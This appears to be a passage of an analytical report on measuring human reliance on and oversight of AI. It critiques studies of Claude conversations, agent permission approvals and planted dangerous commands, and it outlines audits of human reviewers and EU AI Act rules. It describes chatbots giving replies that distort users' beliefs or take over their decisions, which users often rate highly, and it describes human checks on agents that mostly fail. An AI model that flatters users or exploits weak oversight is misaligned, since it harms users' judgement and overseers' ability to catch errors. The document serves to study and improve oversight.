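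The averages also depend heavily on what people use the chatbot for. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one distortion, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Software development made up about 40% of all use, so with fewer programmers the average rate would be much higher, even if the chatbot itself stayed the same.

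Of the three ratings, the one for actions is more useful for studying reliance than the one for beliefs, because it depends more on what the user did. The rating for beliefs depends mostly on what the AI wrote, although the classifier also considered whether the user pushed back, so it is closer to a count of bad advice given than of bad advice accepted.

### Scripts, permission and regret

Sharma and colleagues also describe the behaviour behind the ratings:

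- **Asking for scripts.** Users asked "what should I say" or "give me the script". In one cluster, the AI wrote romantic messages over 50 to 100 or more exchanges, complete with emojis and instructions on how long to wait before replying.
- **Sending text verbatim.** Users answered a draft with "perfect" or "I'll send this", then came back for the next one.
- **Seeking permission.** Users asked "may I" before ordinary decisions. One cluster includes the question "should I shower or eat first".
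- **Later regret.** Users reported that they had sent the AI's message and wrote "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

(These phrases come from Claude's summaries, which illustrate what users wrote without reproducing it exactly.)

The first three are signs of reliance, but none shows that the user relied on the AI too much. Someone who asks for the wording of a difficult message may know what they want to say but write badly. "I'll send this" states only an intention, and the log can't show whether the user edited the message first.

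The classifier was supposed to find people who treated the AI as an authority, but it also flagged many who did the opposite, by requiring the AI to call them "Master". The researchers noticed this only because the cluster descriptions made it obvious, so they could easily have missed a subtler error.

### How well did they test the classifier?

To test Opus's ratings, one person rated 50 conversations on seven scales, giving 350 ratings for comparison. The scales covered the three distortions and four factors that might make them more likely, such as emotional attachment to the AI. Opus's ratings matched the person's exactly in 74% of cases and were within one level in 96%.

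The second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because on a four-level scale a classifier that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". The test conversations were in English, came from users who had rated their chats, and included extra severe cases. Adding severe cases makes sense for testing whether the model detects them, but the test reveals little about how often the model wrongly flags ordinary conversations, which matters most when the true rate is below one in 1,000.

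The initial screening probably makes the rates slightly too low. In a separate test, it discarded about 12% of the conversations that the full classifier would have rated moderate or severe on at least one scale.

### Potential harm and actual harm

Sharma and colleagues mainly measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, because a transcript seldom shows what a person values. They compare a chatbot to a doctor, who controls a patient's treatment and shapes how the patient understands their own health. This creates a potential for harm, but actual harm depends on whether the doctor acts in the patient's interests. Similarly, a user who sends a breakup message written by an AI has been harmed, in this sense, only if the message or the breakup goes against what they value.

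The researchers did look for signs of actual harm in the conversations, such as regret or an action based on a false belief. They found that users had adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations (about 720) and taken distorted actions in 0.018% (about 270). They found no distorted value judgements. Most of the people with distorted beliefs still held them and expressed no regret, so a count based on regret alone would have missed them.

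They consider these figures a probable lower bound, because many people who regret following a chatbot's advice never return to say so. That is a good reason to expect missed cases, but some of the cases counted could still be false. The researchers checked these classifiers on only a handful of examples. If the classifier for actions wrongly flagged 1% of the 13,172 conversations with moderate or severe potential, it would produce about 130 false cases, almost half of those it found.

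The study also has no baseline. In one cluster, users came to believe elaborate conspiracy theories and ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of them. Some may have already had these suspicions and would have acted on them anyway. Sharma and colleagues want future studies to include randomised trials, which could provide a baseline. They cite a 2025 study of ChatGPT by Phang and colleagues that combined such a trial with a similar analysis of conversations, though it was about emotional well-being.

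### The rise over time and users' approval

Anthropic keeps most conversations for a limited time, so Sharma and colleagues studied trends in over 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down between late 2024 and late 2025. The share with moderate or severe potential for distortion rose, most sharply around June 2025.

The increase came soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4. But it continued gradually over several months, and a change caused by the models alone should have appeared at once. People also talked more about personal subjects, but the rate rose within those subjects too, so the change of subject can't fully explain the increase. The researchers don't attribute it to any single cause.

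Perhaps users' behaviour hardly changed and only the mix of rated conversations did. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations, of which 500 are complaints about basic failures and 20 contain a potential distortion. If a better model prevents 300 of those failures and nobody rates the conversations that replace them, the share with a potential distortion rises from 2% to 2.9%, although the number is still 20.

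Alternatively, people may have become more willing to tell the chatbot about their problems. Conversations that showed vulnerability increased substantially, and the researchers doubt that users' lives had become steadily harder. If people censored themselves less over time, the logs would show more vulnerability.

Users gave a thumbs up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for each kind of distortion. This may be partly because people like being agreed with, and because someone who has just adopted a false belief doesn't know it is false. Conversations in which the user had actually adopted a distorted belief also got above-average ratings. Those with actual distortions of value judgements or actions got much lower ratings, partly because the classifier often identified them by the user's regret.

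Sharma and colleagues suggest that people may also like to defer. Their data can't separate these explanations, because nobody knows how the same users would have rated a reply that challenged them. But the result does show that user satisfaction is poor evidence of appropriate reliance.

It also matters for training, since companies use people's preferences to train chatbots. The researchers tested a preference model, which scores possible replies during training, on 360 artificial prompts designed to get the AI to take over the user's judgement. Choosing the model's highest-scoring replies neither substantially increased nor reduced this behaviour. Training may therefore reward such replies less than the raw ratings suggest, but it doesn't reliably discourage them.

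### Studies by outside researchers

In August 2026, Anthropic published details of a programme that let three outside groups study its usage data: a laboratory at Stanford, another at Oxford, and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. Each group wrote its own questions, and Anthropic ran them on about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. The researchers never saw the conversations. Anthropic could review their work for privacy, misuse, confidential information and accuracy, but had no other control over what they published.

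The groups first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations that they could read directly. But WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's data, and some questions that worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on Claude's data. Anthropic withheld the results of one Oxford question because it strongly suspected that a badly phrased prompt had caused misleading descriptions.

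METR is studying how much time coding agents save, which has little bearing on whether people check the agents' work. Oxford's early results are more relevant because, according to Anthropic, they show that users tended to push back when Claude refused or disagreed with them. This makes pushback a doubtful measure of vigilance, since it includes people resisting a correction they should have accepted. Neither group had published its full paper by early December 2026.

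In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (2026), Shao, Zhao and colleagues at Stanford classified 249,834 conversations by what the user mainly did with Claude's output: use it directly, ask for explanations, adapt it, criticise it or reject it. Adapting it was the most common response at every level of stakes. Direct use fell from 21% of conversations with the lowest stakes to 13% of those with the highest, such as drafting a contract. Users rejected the output in at most 2% of conversations at any level.

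These figures suggest that people take more care when more is at stake, but they don't show how often people check. Each conversation gets one label, so someone who mostly adapts a contract but also challenges one clause doesn't count as a critic. Adapting doesn't prove that someone checked, and neither does a large edit distance.

Shao and colleagues interpret one result in two ways. Asking for explanations rose from 11% of conversations in the second-highest category of stakes to 21% in the highest, while adapting fell from 60% to 52%. They first describe this as users scrutinising the output most closely before relying on it, but in their conclusion they warn that the same shift might weaken human oversight where it matters most. Both sceptics and trusting learners ask for explanations, so we can't tell from the label which interpretation is right.

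Their results on "friction", meaning anything that slows the user down, have a similar problem. Of the conversations in which users corrected a factual error by the AI, 77% led to clarification, refinement or learning. But users can only correct errors they notice, so this figure leaves out the ones they missed.

The classifier's accuracy is also less certain than the sample size suggests. For each question, the researchers compared Claude's answers with their own on ten WildChat conversations. The answers initially matched 56% of the time, and the researchers reworded the questions until all the answers matched on the same conversations. Even if Claude answered correctly on ten out of ten new conversations, its true accuracy could still be about 70%.

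Summaries of such studies can also omit which conversations a percentage is based on. Anthropic says the Stanford group found that over half of Claude conversations involved consequential tasks, meaning work that affects other people or is hard to undo. The paper's figure is 56%, but that excludes the 34% of conversations that had no task to assess. About 37% of all conversations involved consequential tasks.

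### Counting doubts

Anthropic's *The AI Fluency Index* (2026) counts doubts more directly. Claude reviewed 9,830 conversations from a week in January 2026 and marked each of 11 user behaviours as present or absent in each one. Three of the behaviours involve checking: asking the AI to explain its reasoning, checking facts and pointing out missing context. A single doubt is enough for a behaviour to count as present, and one conversation can count towards all three.

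Users who built on earlier replies instead of accepting the first one were 5.6 times as likely to question the AI's reasoning. Anthropic therefore advises people to stay in the conversation, but acknowledges that the link may not be causal. Conversation length alone could explain much of the difference. If a user has a 2% chance of questioning the AI in each message, the chance that they do so at least once is 6% in a conversation with three messages and 22% in one with 12, even though the user is equally sceptical in both.

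When Claude produced a document, an app or some code, users were less likely to point out missing context (by 5.2 percentage points), check facts (3.7 points) or ask for its reasoning (3.1 points). Conversation length is unlikely to explain this, because users refined the work more often in these conversations than in others. Polished results may have looked finished, or users may have tested the code or shown the document to a colleague, which the log doesn't record.

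### Approving an agent's actions

Coding agents leave a more precise record of oversight, because the software logs each approval. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally asked for permission before each action by default, but users could let it run without asking. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions had every action approved automatically in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among people with 750 sessions.

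That may not be growing complacency, because experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the work the agent does before it stops or the user stops it. Anthropic concludes that experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong.

This is plausible, but not every interruption is a check. In about 32% of interruptions, users supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. New users also have less need to interrupt, since they can refuse an action when the agent asks. People who found the agent unreliable may have stopped using it long before their 750th session.

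Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97% of permission requests but rejected 39% of the plans the agent proposed. The company sees the 97% as a sign that many people click without reading. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a careful user would also approve 97% of requests if 97% were safe.

People may reject plans because they care what the agent builds, and approve commands because they have sensibly left the details to it, so the contrast between the two doesn't settle the question either. Anthropic estimated in its study of coding sessions that people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it.

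The 97% also excludes actions the agent no longer asked permission for. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began with the checks off.

Anthropic had to plant errors to learn whether people were checking. Through a research vendor, it paid 1,053 professional testers to do coding work. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

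If the testers refused safe commands about as often as ordinary users refuse requests (3%), their d′ would be about 0.8, which indicates some ability to tell dangerous commands from safe ones, and their c would be about −1.5, which indicates an extreme willingness to approve.

The testers weren't working on their own code, and people may be more careful when their own files are at risk. Anthropic was also arguing for an automated check that replaces most approvals, and the testers' low score supports its case. Still, an obviously dangerous command should be among the easier planted errors to catch, so the result is strong evidence that a recorded approval doesn't prove the user reviewed the command. The automated check became the default for new sessions on several plans on 14 August 2026, so approval counts will cover a shrinking share of what the agent does.

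### Who controls the logs

AI companies decide which usage data to release. In *We still don’t know how people are really using AI*, Guo quotes Anka Reuel, a Stanford doctoral student, who says of the companies' reports that "there is no independent source to corroborate it". Reuel co-leads the AI Observatory, a public platform that collects and analyses real conversations with AI systems.

Anthropic's programme only partly addresses this complaint. The outside groups chose their questions and could publish unwelcome results, but Anthropic picked groups it already knew, ran the analysis with its own model, and altered or removed clusters covering 3% to 4% of conversations in each study. Anthropic has released the data the groups received, so other researchers can at least check the calculations.

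*Who's in Charge?* has four authors, two of whom worked at Anthropic. Its finding that users prefer potentially harmful conversations is awkward for a company that sells a chatbot, which makes it easier to believe than a flattering result would be. The comparison between human approval and Anthropic's own automated check deserves more suspicion.

Even with independent access to these logs, researchers would see only what people sent. Unlike the data in the Facebook study of abandoned drafts, the logs don't record when someone deletes a question, let alone when someone decides not to type one. The most cautious people may also be missing from the samples. METR's sample, for example, came only from users who had agreed to let Anthropic use their data to improve its models, and people who worry about who reads their conversations are presumably less likely to agree.

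## How can an organisation test whether its human reviewers still review?

Most organisations with human reviewers already have one figure about them, because the software logs it:

override rate = AI outputs that reviewers change or reject ÷ all AI outputs they review

The acceptance rate is hard to interpret because a careful reviewer and one who reads nothing can have the same rate. Suppose an AI system is wrong in 2% of cases, and two reviewers each handle 1,000 cases and accept 98% of the outputs. One reads every file and rejects exactly the 20 wrong outputs. The other never opens a file and rejects 20 outputs at random, which catches 0.4 errors on average.

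A reviewer who accepts every output may still be doing the job properly, at least for a while. If the AI makes mistakes in 2% of cases, there is a 36% chance (0.98⁵⁰) that a batch of 50 contains none, and a perfect reviewer would then reject nothing. A minimum override rate wouldn't help, since reviewers could meet it by rejecting outputs at random.

The rate is more useful as a warning sign. If it falls from 6% to 1% in a year and the AI hasn't improved, the organisation should find out why.

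### Override rates in public bodies

Spanish police use a tool called VioGén to estimate the risk that someone who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will be attacked again. Eticas, which audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the tool's risk level in about 95% of cases. Officers could raise the level but not lower it, so their changes don't show how often they thought it was too high. They may have kept the level so often because they seldom found a reason to raise it, or because they seldom looked for one. Later attacks can't reliably show which is true, because police protect people rated as high risk, and when that protection works, a correct rating looks like a false alarm.

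In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect see a risk score for each one, and a technical fault caused some of the scores to be miscalculated. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the tool's recommendation when the score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The fault worked much like planted errors, and the result is good evidence that the staff, as a group, were using information besides the score. It doesn't show how many serious errors any one of them would catch.

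An average override rate can also hide differences in how often reviewers override advice about different groups of people. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) call it "selective adherence" when people follow advice more readily because it fits a stereotype. They ran three experiments in the Netherlands and found no sign that people deferred more to an algorithm than to a human expert. In the second experiment, people followed advice from either source more often when it matched a stereotype. Civil servants in the third experiment did not, perhaps because a recent scandal over discrimination in childcare benefits had made officials more careful.

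These were experiments, so they don't provide override rates from real workplaces, but they are a reason to break the rate down by group. If reviewers reject 8% of fraud alerts about one group and 2% of an equal number about another, the overall rate is 5%, which hides the difference. The gap might only mean that the AI makes more mistakes about the first group, so an auditor would need to read some of the cases.

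An organisation that wants to know whether reviewers catch errors needs a stronger audit. The table lists four.

| Audit | What the organisation does | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted errors | Inserts outputs it knows to be wrong | Share of them that reviewers catch | Kinds of error that nobody thought to plant |
| Blind second review | Gives finished cases to someone who can't see the AI's output | Real errors that the first reviewer accepted | Errors that the second reviewer also makes |
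| Withheld output | Hides the AI's output in a random share of cases | How much the AI changes decisions | Whether the changes are improvements |
| Time per case | Compares approval times with the time needed to read a file | Approvals too fast to be reviews | Slow approvals by people who weren't reading |

### Planting errors in a live queue

One model is the threat image projection software that airports use to test baggage screeners. It inserts a picture of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray image of a real passenger's bag. After the screener responds or runs out of time, a message reveals that the item was fake. The airport thus collects a record of which fake items screeners catch and miss during ordinary shifts.

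An office that reviews AI outputs could do something similar:

1. Collect mistakes that the AI has really made, including subtle ones.
2. Ask experts to confirm that each case has a clear right answer, which a reviewer could find in the file.
3. Give the same cases to comparable reviewers without the AI's output. If they get only 80% right, a catch rate of 75% with the AI is little worse than their unaided performance.
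4. Insert the cases at random times, in a format that reviewers can't distinguish from real ones.
5. Count rejections of correct outputs too, because someone who rejects everything will catch every planted error.
6. Reveal each planted case after the decision and remove it from the queue.

The second step is difficult when the possible error is unfairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) discusses a hiring tool whose provider promises that the selection rate for any group will be at least 80% of the highest group's rate. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%, which breaches the promise. But the difference is one person, and an employer might reasonably judge the process fair. This result would make a poor planted error, because a reviewer who accepts it hasn't clearly missed anything.

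Suppose reviewers catch 45 of 60 planted errors, or 75%. The Wilson formula, a standard way to calculate the uncertainty of a proportion, gives the 95% confidence interval as

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

where p is 0.75, n is 60 and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 63% to 84%. If the organisation's standard is 80%, this result doesn't show that the reviewers fall short of it, nor that they meet it. Estimating the rate to within five points would take about 290 planted errors.

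Judging individuals is much harder. If one case in every 50 is a planted error and a reviewer handles 40 cases a day, that reviewer will need 75 working days to see 60 planted errors. Dividing the 60 among ten people is quicker, but then each sees only six, and if someone catches three, the interval for their detection rate runs from 19% to 81%. Disciplining people on such evidence would mostly punish bad luck. The interval for the whole team is also somewhat too narrow if a few careless people account for most of the misses, because the formula treats all 60 results as independent.

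Planting errors can also improve the performance it is meant to measure. If the AI is wrong in 2% of cases and planted errors add another 2%, reviewers see errors about twice as often, and people tend to miss a smaller share of errors when errors are more common. Knowing that a test may come at any time could also make reviewers more careful. These effects are useful if the organisation plans to keep planting errors indefinitely, because the test then becomes part of the safeguard. A single exercise, however, will probably overestimate the share of errors reviewers catch during the rest of the year.

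### Deception, consent and removal

Planting errors deceives staff, but an employer can limit the deception by announcing that it plants them, explaining why and saying who will see the results, while keeping the timing and the cases secret. Airport screeners work under roughly these conditions. A secret programme might show slightly more natural behaviour, but staff who discovered it would have good reason to resent it and might start treating every odd case as a trap.

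Consent is a weak safeguard at work, because employees may fear losing their jobs if they refuse. Limits on how managers use the results probably protect people better. An employer could agree with staff representatives to report only team results, and to look first for causes such as workload or a confusing screen. In some countries, including Germany, employers generally need a works council's agreement to introduce this kind of technical monitoring.

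The more serious danger is that a planted error escapes. If a reviewer accepts a false "no tumour" on a real patient's scan, the hospital must make sure that nobody acts on it. Using an invented patient avoids that particular harm, but an invented case can still trigger a real appointment, payment or police visit. The software should therefore:

- keep a list of planted cases where reviewers can't see it;
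- block every action that would normally follow the decision;
- reveal the error immediately, and send any real case underneath it for a proper review;
- check each day that the number of cases removed equals the number inserted.

The organisation also needs to keep planted cases out of its statistics and any data used to train the AI. Where a delay of a few minutes could hurt someone, as in an emergency department, a simulated test would be safer.

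### Reviewing without the AI's output

An organisation can use a blind second review to look for real errors. It draws a random sample of finished cases and gives them to another reviewer, who sees neither the AI's output nor the first reviewer's decision. A panel then settles any disagreements.

Suppose the AI was wrong in 20 of 1,000 sampled cases, and the first reviewer corrected eight of these errors and accepted 12. The second reviewer gets nine of those 12 right but makes 40 mistakes on other cases, so the panel has 49 new disagreements to settle. If it settles them all correctly, the organisation will know of 17 AI errors, of which the first reviewer caught eight, or 47%. The true figure is 40%, because both reviewers missed the other three errors. A blind review therefore tends to overstate the share of errors the first reviewer catches, especially if some errors are hard for everyone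 to spot. It is also expensive, because the organisation pays for 1,000 more reviews of a sample that contains only 20 AI errors.

Hiding the AI's output in randomly chosen cases measures how much the AI changes reviewers' decisions. Suppose a benefits office hides the output in 500 of 5,000 cases, and reviewers refer 6% of those cases for investigation, compared with 4% of the rest. The 95% interval for the difference runs from just below zero to about four percentage points, so the difference could be due to chance. Hiding the output in half of the cases would narrow the interval to about one to three points, but the office would lose the AI's help in 2,500 cases.

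A real difference would show that the AI makes reviewers less likely to refer people. They might be missing more fraud, or they might be referring fewer innocent people. To find out which, the office would have to establish the right answer in a sample of cases from both groups.

If the AI is more accurate than the reviewers, hiding its output leads to worse decisions. The organisation can reduce this risk by showing reviewers the output after they record a first decision.

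Time stamps cost almost nothing by comparison, and Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that experts could examine them for signs of inattention. They are most useful for catching very fast approvals. If a file takes three minutes to read and someone approves it four seconds after first opening it, they have not read it. A slow approval is much weaker evidence that someone reviewed the file.

### Comparing what reviewers write

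An organisation can also test whether the AI has changed the notes or reasons its reviewers write. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, tested this in a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China. Two-thirds of the patients, chosen at random, first spoke to a chatbot about their symptoms, and the chatbot then wrote the specialist a report that included possible diagnoses, tests and treatments. For the rest, the specialist received only the patient's age and sex.

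The trial was in effect a large withheld-output experiment. Tao and colleagues took 876 of the specialists' notes, 576 of them from consultations with a chatbot report. They trained a classifier on two-thirds of the 876 to identify which came from consultations with a report. If specialists had copied the reports, the classifier should have been able to tell the notes apart.

It could barely do so. Its F1 score on the remaining notes was 0.57. This measure combines precision (the share of notes labelled "assisted" that really were) with recall (the share of assisted notes that the classifier found):

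F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

About 66% of the notes were assisted. A coin toss would therefore have a precision of 0.66 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.57, the same as the classifier's.

Tao and colleagues call this "compelling evidence against the direct adoption" of the chatbot's content. It does make wholesale copying unlikely, but the trial was designed to prevent it, because specialists read the report on the patient's phone and couldn't paste from it. The result is much weaker evidence about whether the reports influenced their judgement. If specialists had adopted a wrong diagnosis in 5% of the assisted consultations, about 29 of the 576 notes would contain one, and each would look like an ordinary note about a different illness. The researchers also found no difference in the number of diagnoses, tests and treatments, but replacing a right diagnosis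 with a wrong one doesn't change the number of diagnoses.

Other results from the trial suggest that the reports had some influence. Of the 111 specialists, 63 named the preliminary diagnoses among the most valuable features. Raters judged that the report's diagnosis substantially agreed with the specialist's note in 67% of assisted cases. In most of the rest, the note contained no diagnosis to compare. When the note did contain one, agreement was above 90%. Like a 98% acceptance rate, this could mean that the chatbot was usually right, that specialists deferred to it, or both. The researchers could have separated these explanations by having the chatbot interview the control patients too and hiding its reports, as Cusacovich and colleagues did with their diagnostic assistant.

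Specialists spent an average of 15 seconds on each chatbot report, and their consultations were 29% shorter than those without one (3.1 minutes versus 4.4). They may have stopped asking questions, or they may have skipped only those the chatbot had already asked. An auditor couldn't tell which from the time stamps alone. The trial had no planted errors, so it can't show whether specialists would have noticed a wrong report.

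Before using this method, an organisation should check that its classifier can detect copying, for example by including some notes that staff have deliberately based on the AI's text. Otherwise, a score no better than chance may only mean that the classifier is weak or the notes are very short.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act regulates "high-risk" systems, including many used in hiring, education and credit scoring. Article 14 requires providers, the companies that develop these systems, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, override its outputs and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the Act calls automation bias. Laux and Ruschemeier know of no earlier EU law that mentions a cognitive bias by name.

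Laux and Ruschemeier's first main criticism is that the Act asks for awareness, which may not reduce the bias. Skitka's findings support this concern, since the lesson on automation bias reduced only the flight students' commission errors. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that, because Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, providers should have to show that their measures work. That is a reasonable reading, but a provider could reply that the text requires it only to make awareness possible.

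Laux and Ruschemeier's second criticism is that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on only one of the parties that should bear it. Automation bias arises at the deployer, the organisation that uses the system and controls workload, training and staffing. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, but doesn't mention automation bias. They think courts could read the two articles together and hold deployers responsible for what they control.

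They also see a gap in the rules on which systems count as high-risk. A provider can exempt some systems by judging for itself that they only support a human assessment. Yet reviewers may come to rely too much on exactly the kind of system that is only meant to support them.

A breach would be hard to prove because a single bad decision rarely shows bias, and recreating the working conditions in an experiment afterwards is slow and expensive. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses who examine records of how the oversight worked. An organisation that had regularly planted errors would have much better evidence, although that evidence might be unfavourable to it.

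These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates. Companies can keep selling a model that was on the market before the relevant date without meeting the requirements, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. The regulation also softened a separate duty to train staff. Providers and deployers must support their staff's understanding of AI but don't have to guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

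Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. European data protection authorities have said that human involvement must be meaningful, which rules out a token signature. According to Laux and Ruschemeier, the EU Court of Justice's ruling on the German credit agency SCHUFA means that a lender's decision can count as automated if it depends decisively on an automated score, even when an employee has the formal power to decide otherwise. A lender could therefore comply with the AI Act's oversight rules and still break the GDPR. Hiding the score from loan officers in a random share of cases would show directly how much their decisions depend on it.

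### Do any official standards specify a test?

The EU is waiting for harmonised standards, technical documents that companies can follow to be presumed compliant with the AI Act. Only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026, when European Parliament Research updated its timeline, *AI Act* (2025).

DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft standard on human oversight from the German standards body, includes a clause called "Testing for automation bias". The contents list puts this clause, the one before it on awareness and the start of the next topic on the same page, which leaves little room for details such as how many errors to plant or what catch rate is acceptable. According to DIN, the public consultation closed on 7 October 2026, and the text may still change.

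The EU AI Act's strictest rule on human review covers systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical traits. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can waive this for police and border authorities. This is weaker than a blind review because both people know which match the system proposed.

Regulators have published interim guidance for use until the standards are ready. Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA (2025), issued recommendations on human oversight. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, published a checklist for automated decisions. It covers whether training addresses automation bias and includes exercises based on known failures of the system (EDPS, 2026). Such exercises resemble a planted-error test, but trainees know to look for mistakes.

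Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) compare checklists with tests in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation*. A checklist can confirm that a stop button exists and that reviewers have heard of automation bias, but not that they catch errors. The authors warn that without concrete standards, almost any arrangement could pass as compliant. But tests require expertise that small companies often lack, the results may not carry over from one workplace to another, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff.

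Langer and colleagues suggest combining checklists with tests, for example by running a test when the checklist gives an unclear result. But a checklist can give a clear result even when nobody in the office reads the files. It would be safer to test a small random sample of organisations regardless of their checklist results, and to reserve larger tests for systems whose errors do the most damage. Laux and Ruschemeier describe testing every oversight scheme as a possible "gold standard", but doubt that legislators or standards bodies will want to impose the cost.

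### Auditing for self-censorship

No comparable audit seems to exist for self-censorship among staff or the public. The Oversight Board's audit of political speech tested chatbots rather than people, and the American unions' figures came from members' own reports of their behaviour. Article 14 concerns how people treat an AI system's outputs, so it doesn't cover what they are afraid to type into it.

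These methods are also hard to apply to self-censorship. An auditor can plant a wrong output and see whether a reviewer catches it, but can't make an employee want to ask something and then see whether they hold back. The closest equivalent would be to vary how much people fear being observed. An employer could guarantee randomly chosen teams that no manager will ever see their chatbot conversations, then compare how often those teams and the others ask about subjects such as illness, pay or misconduct. A public body could do the same with the privacy notice on a benefits chatbot. It could also check whether people who avoid a subject in the chat drop it altogether or raise it by telephone.

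Such an audit would depend on people believing the guarantee, and it would require counting the sensitive questions. Software could do this without showing anyone the conversations, but employees who already suspect that their employer reads their chats may not be reassured.
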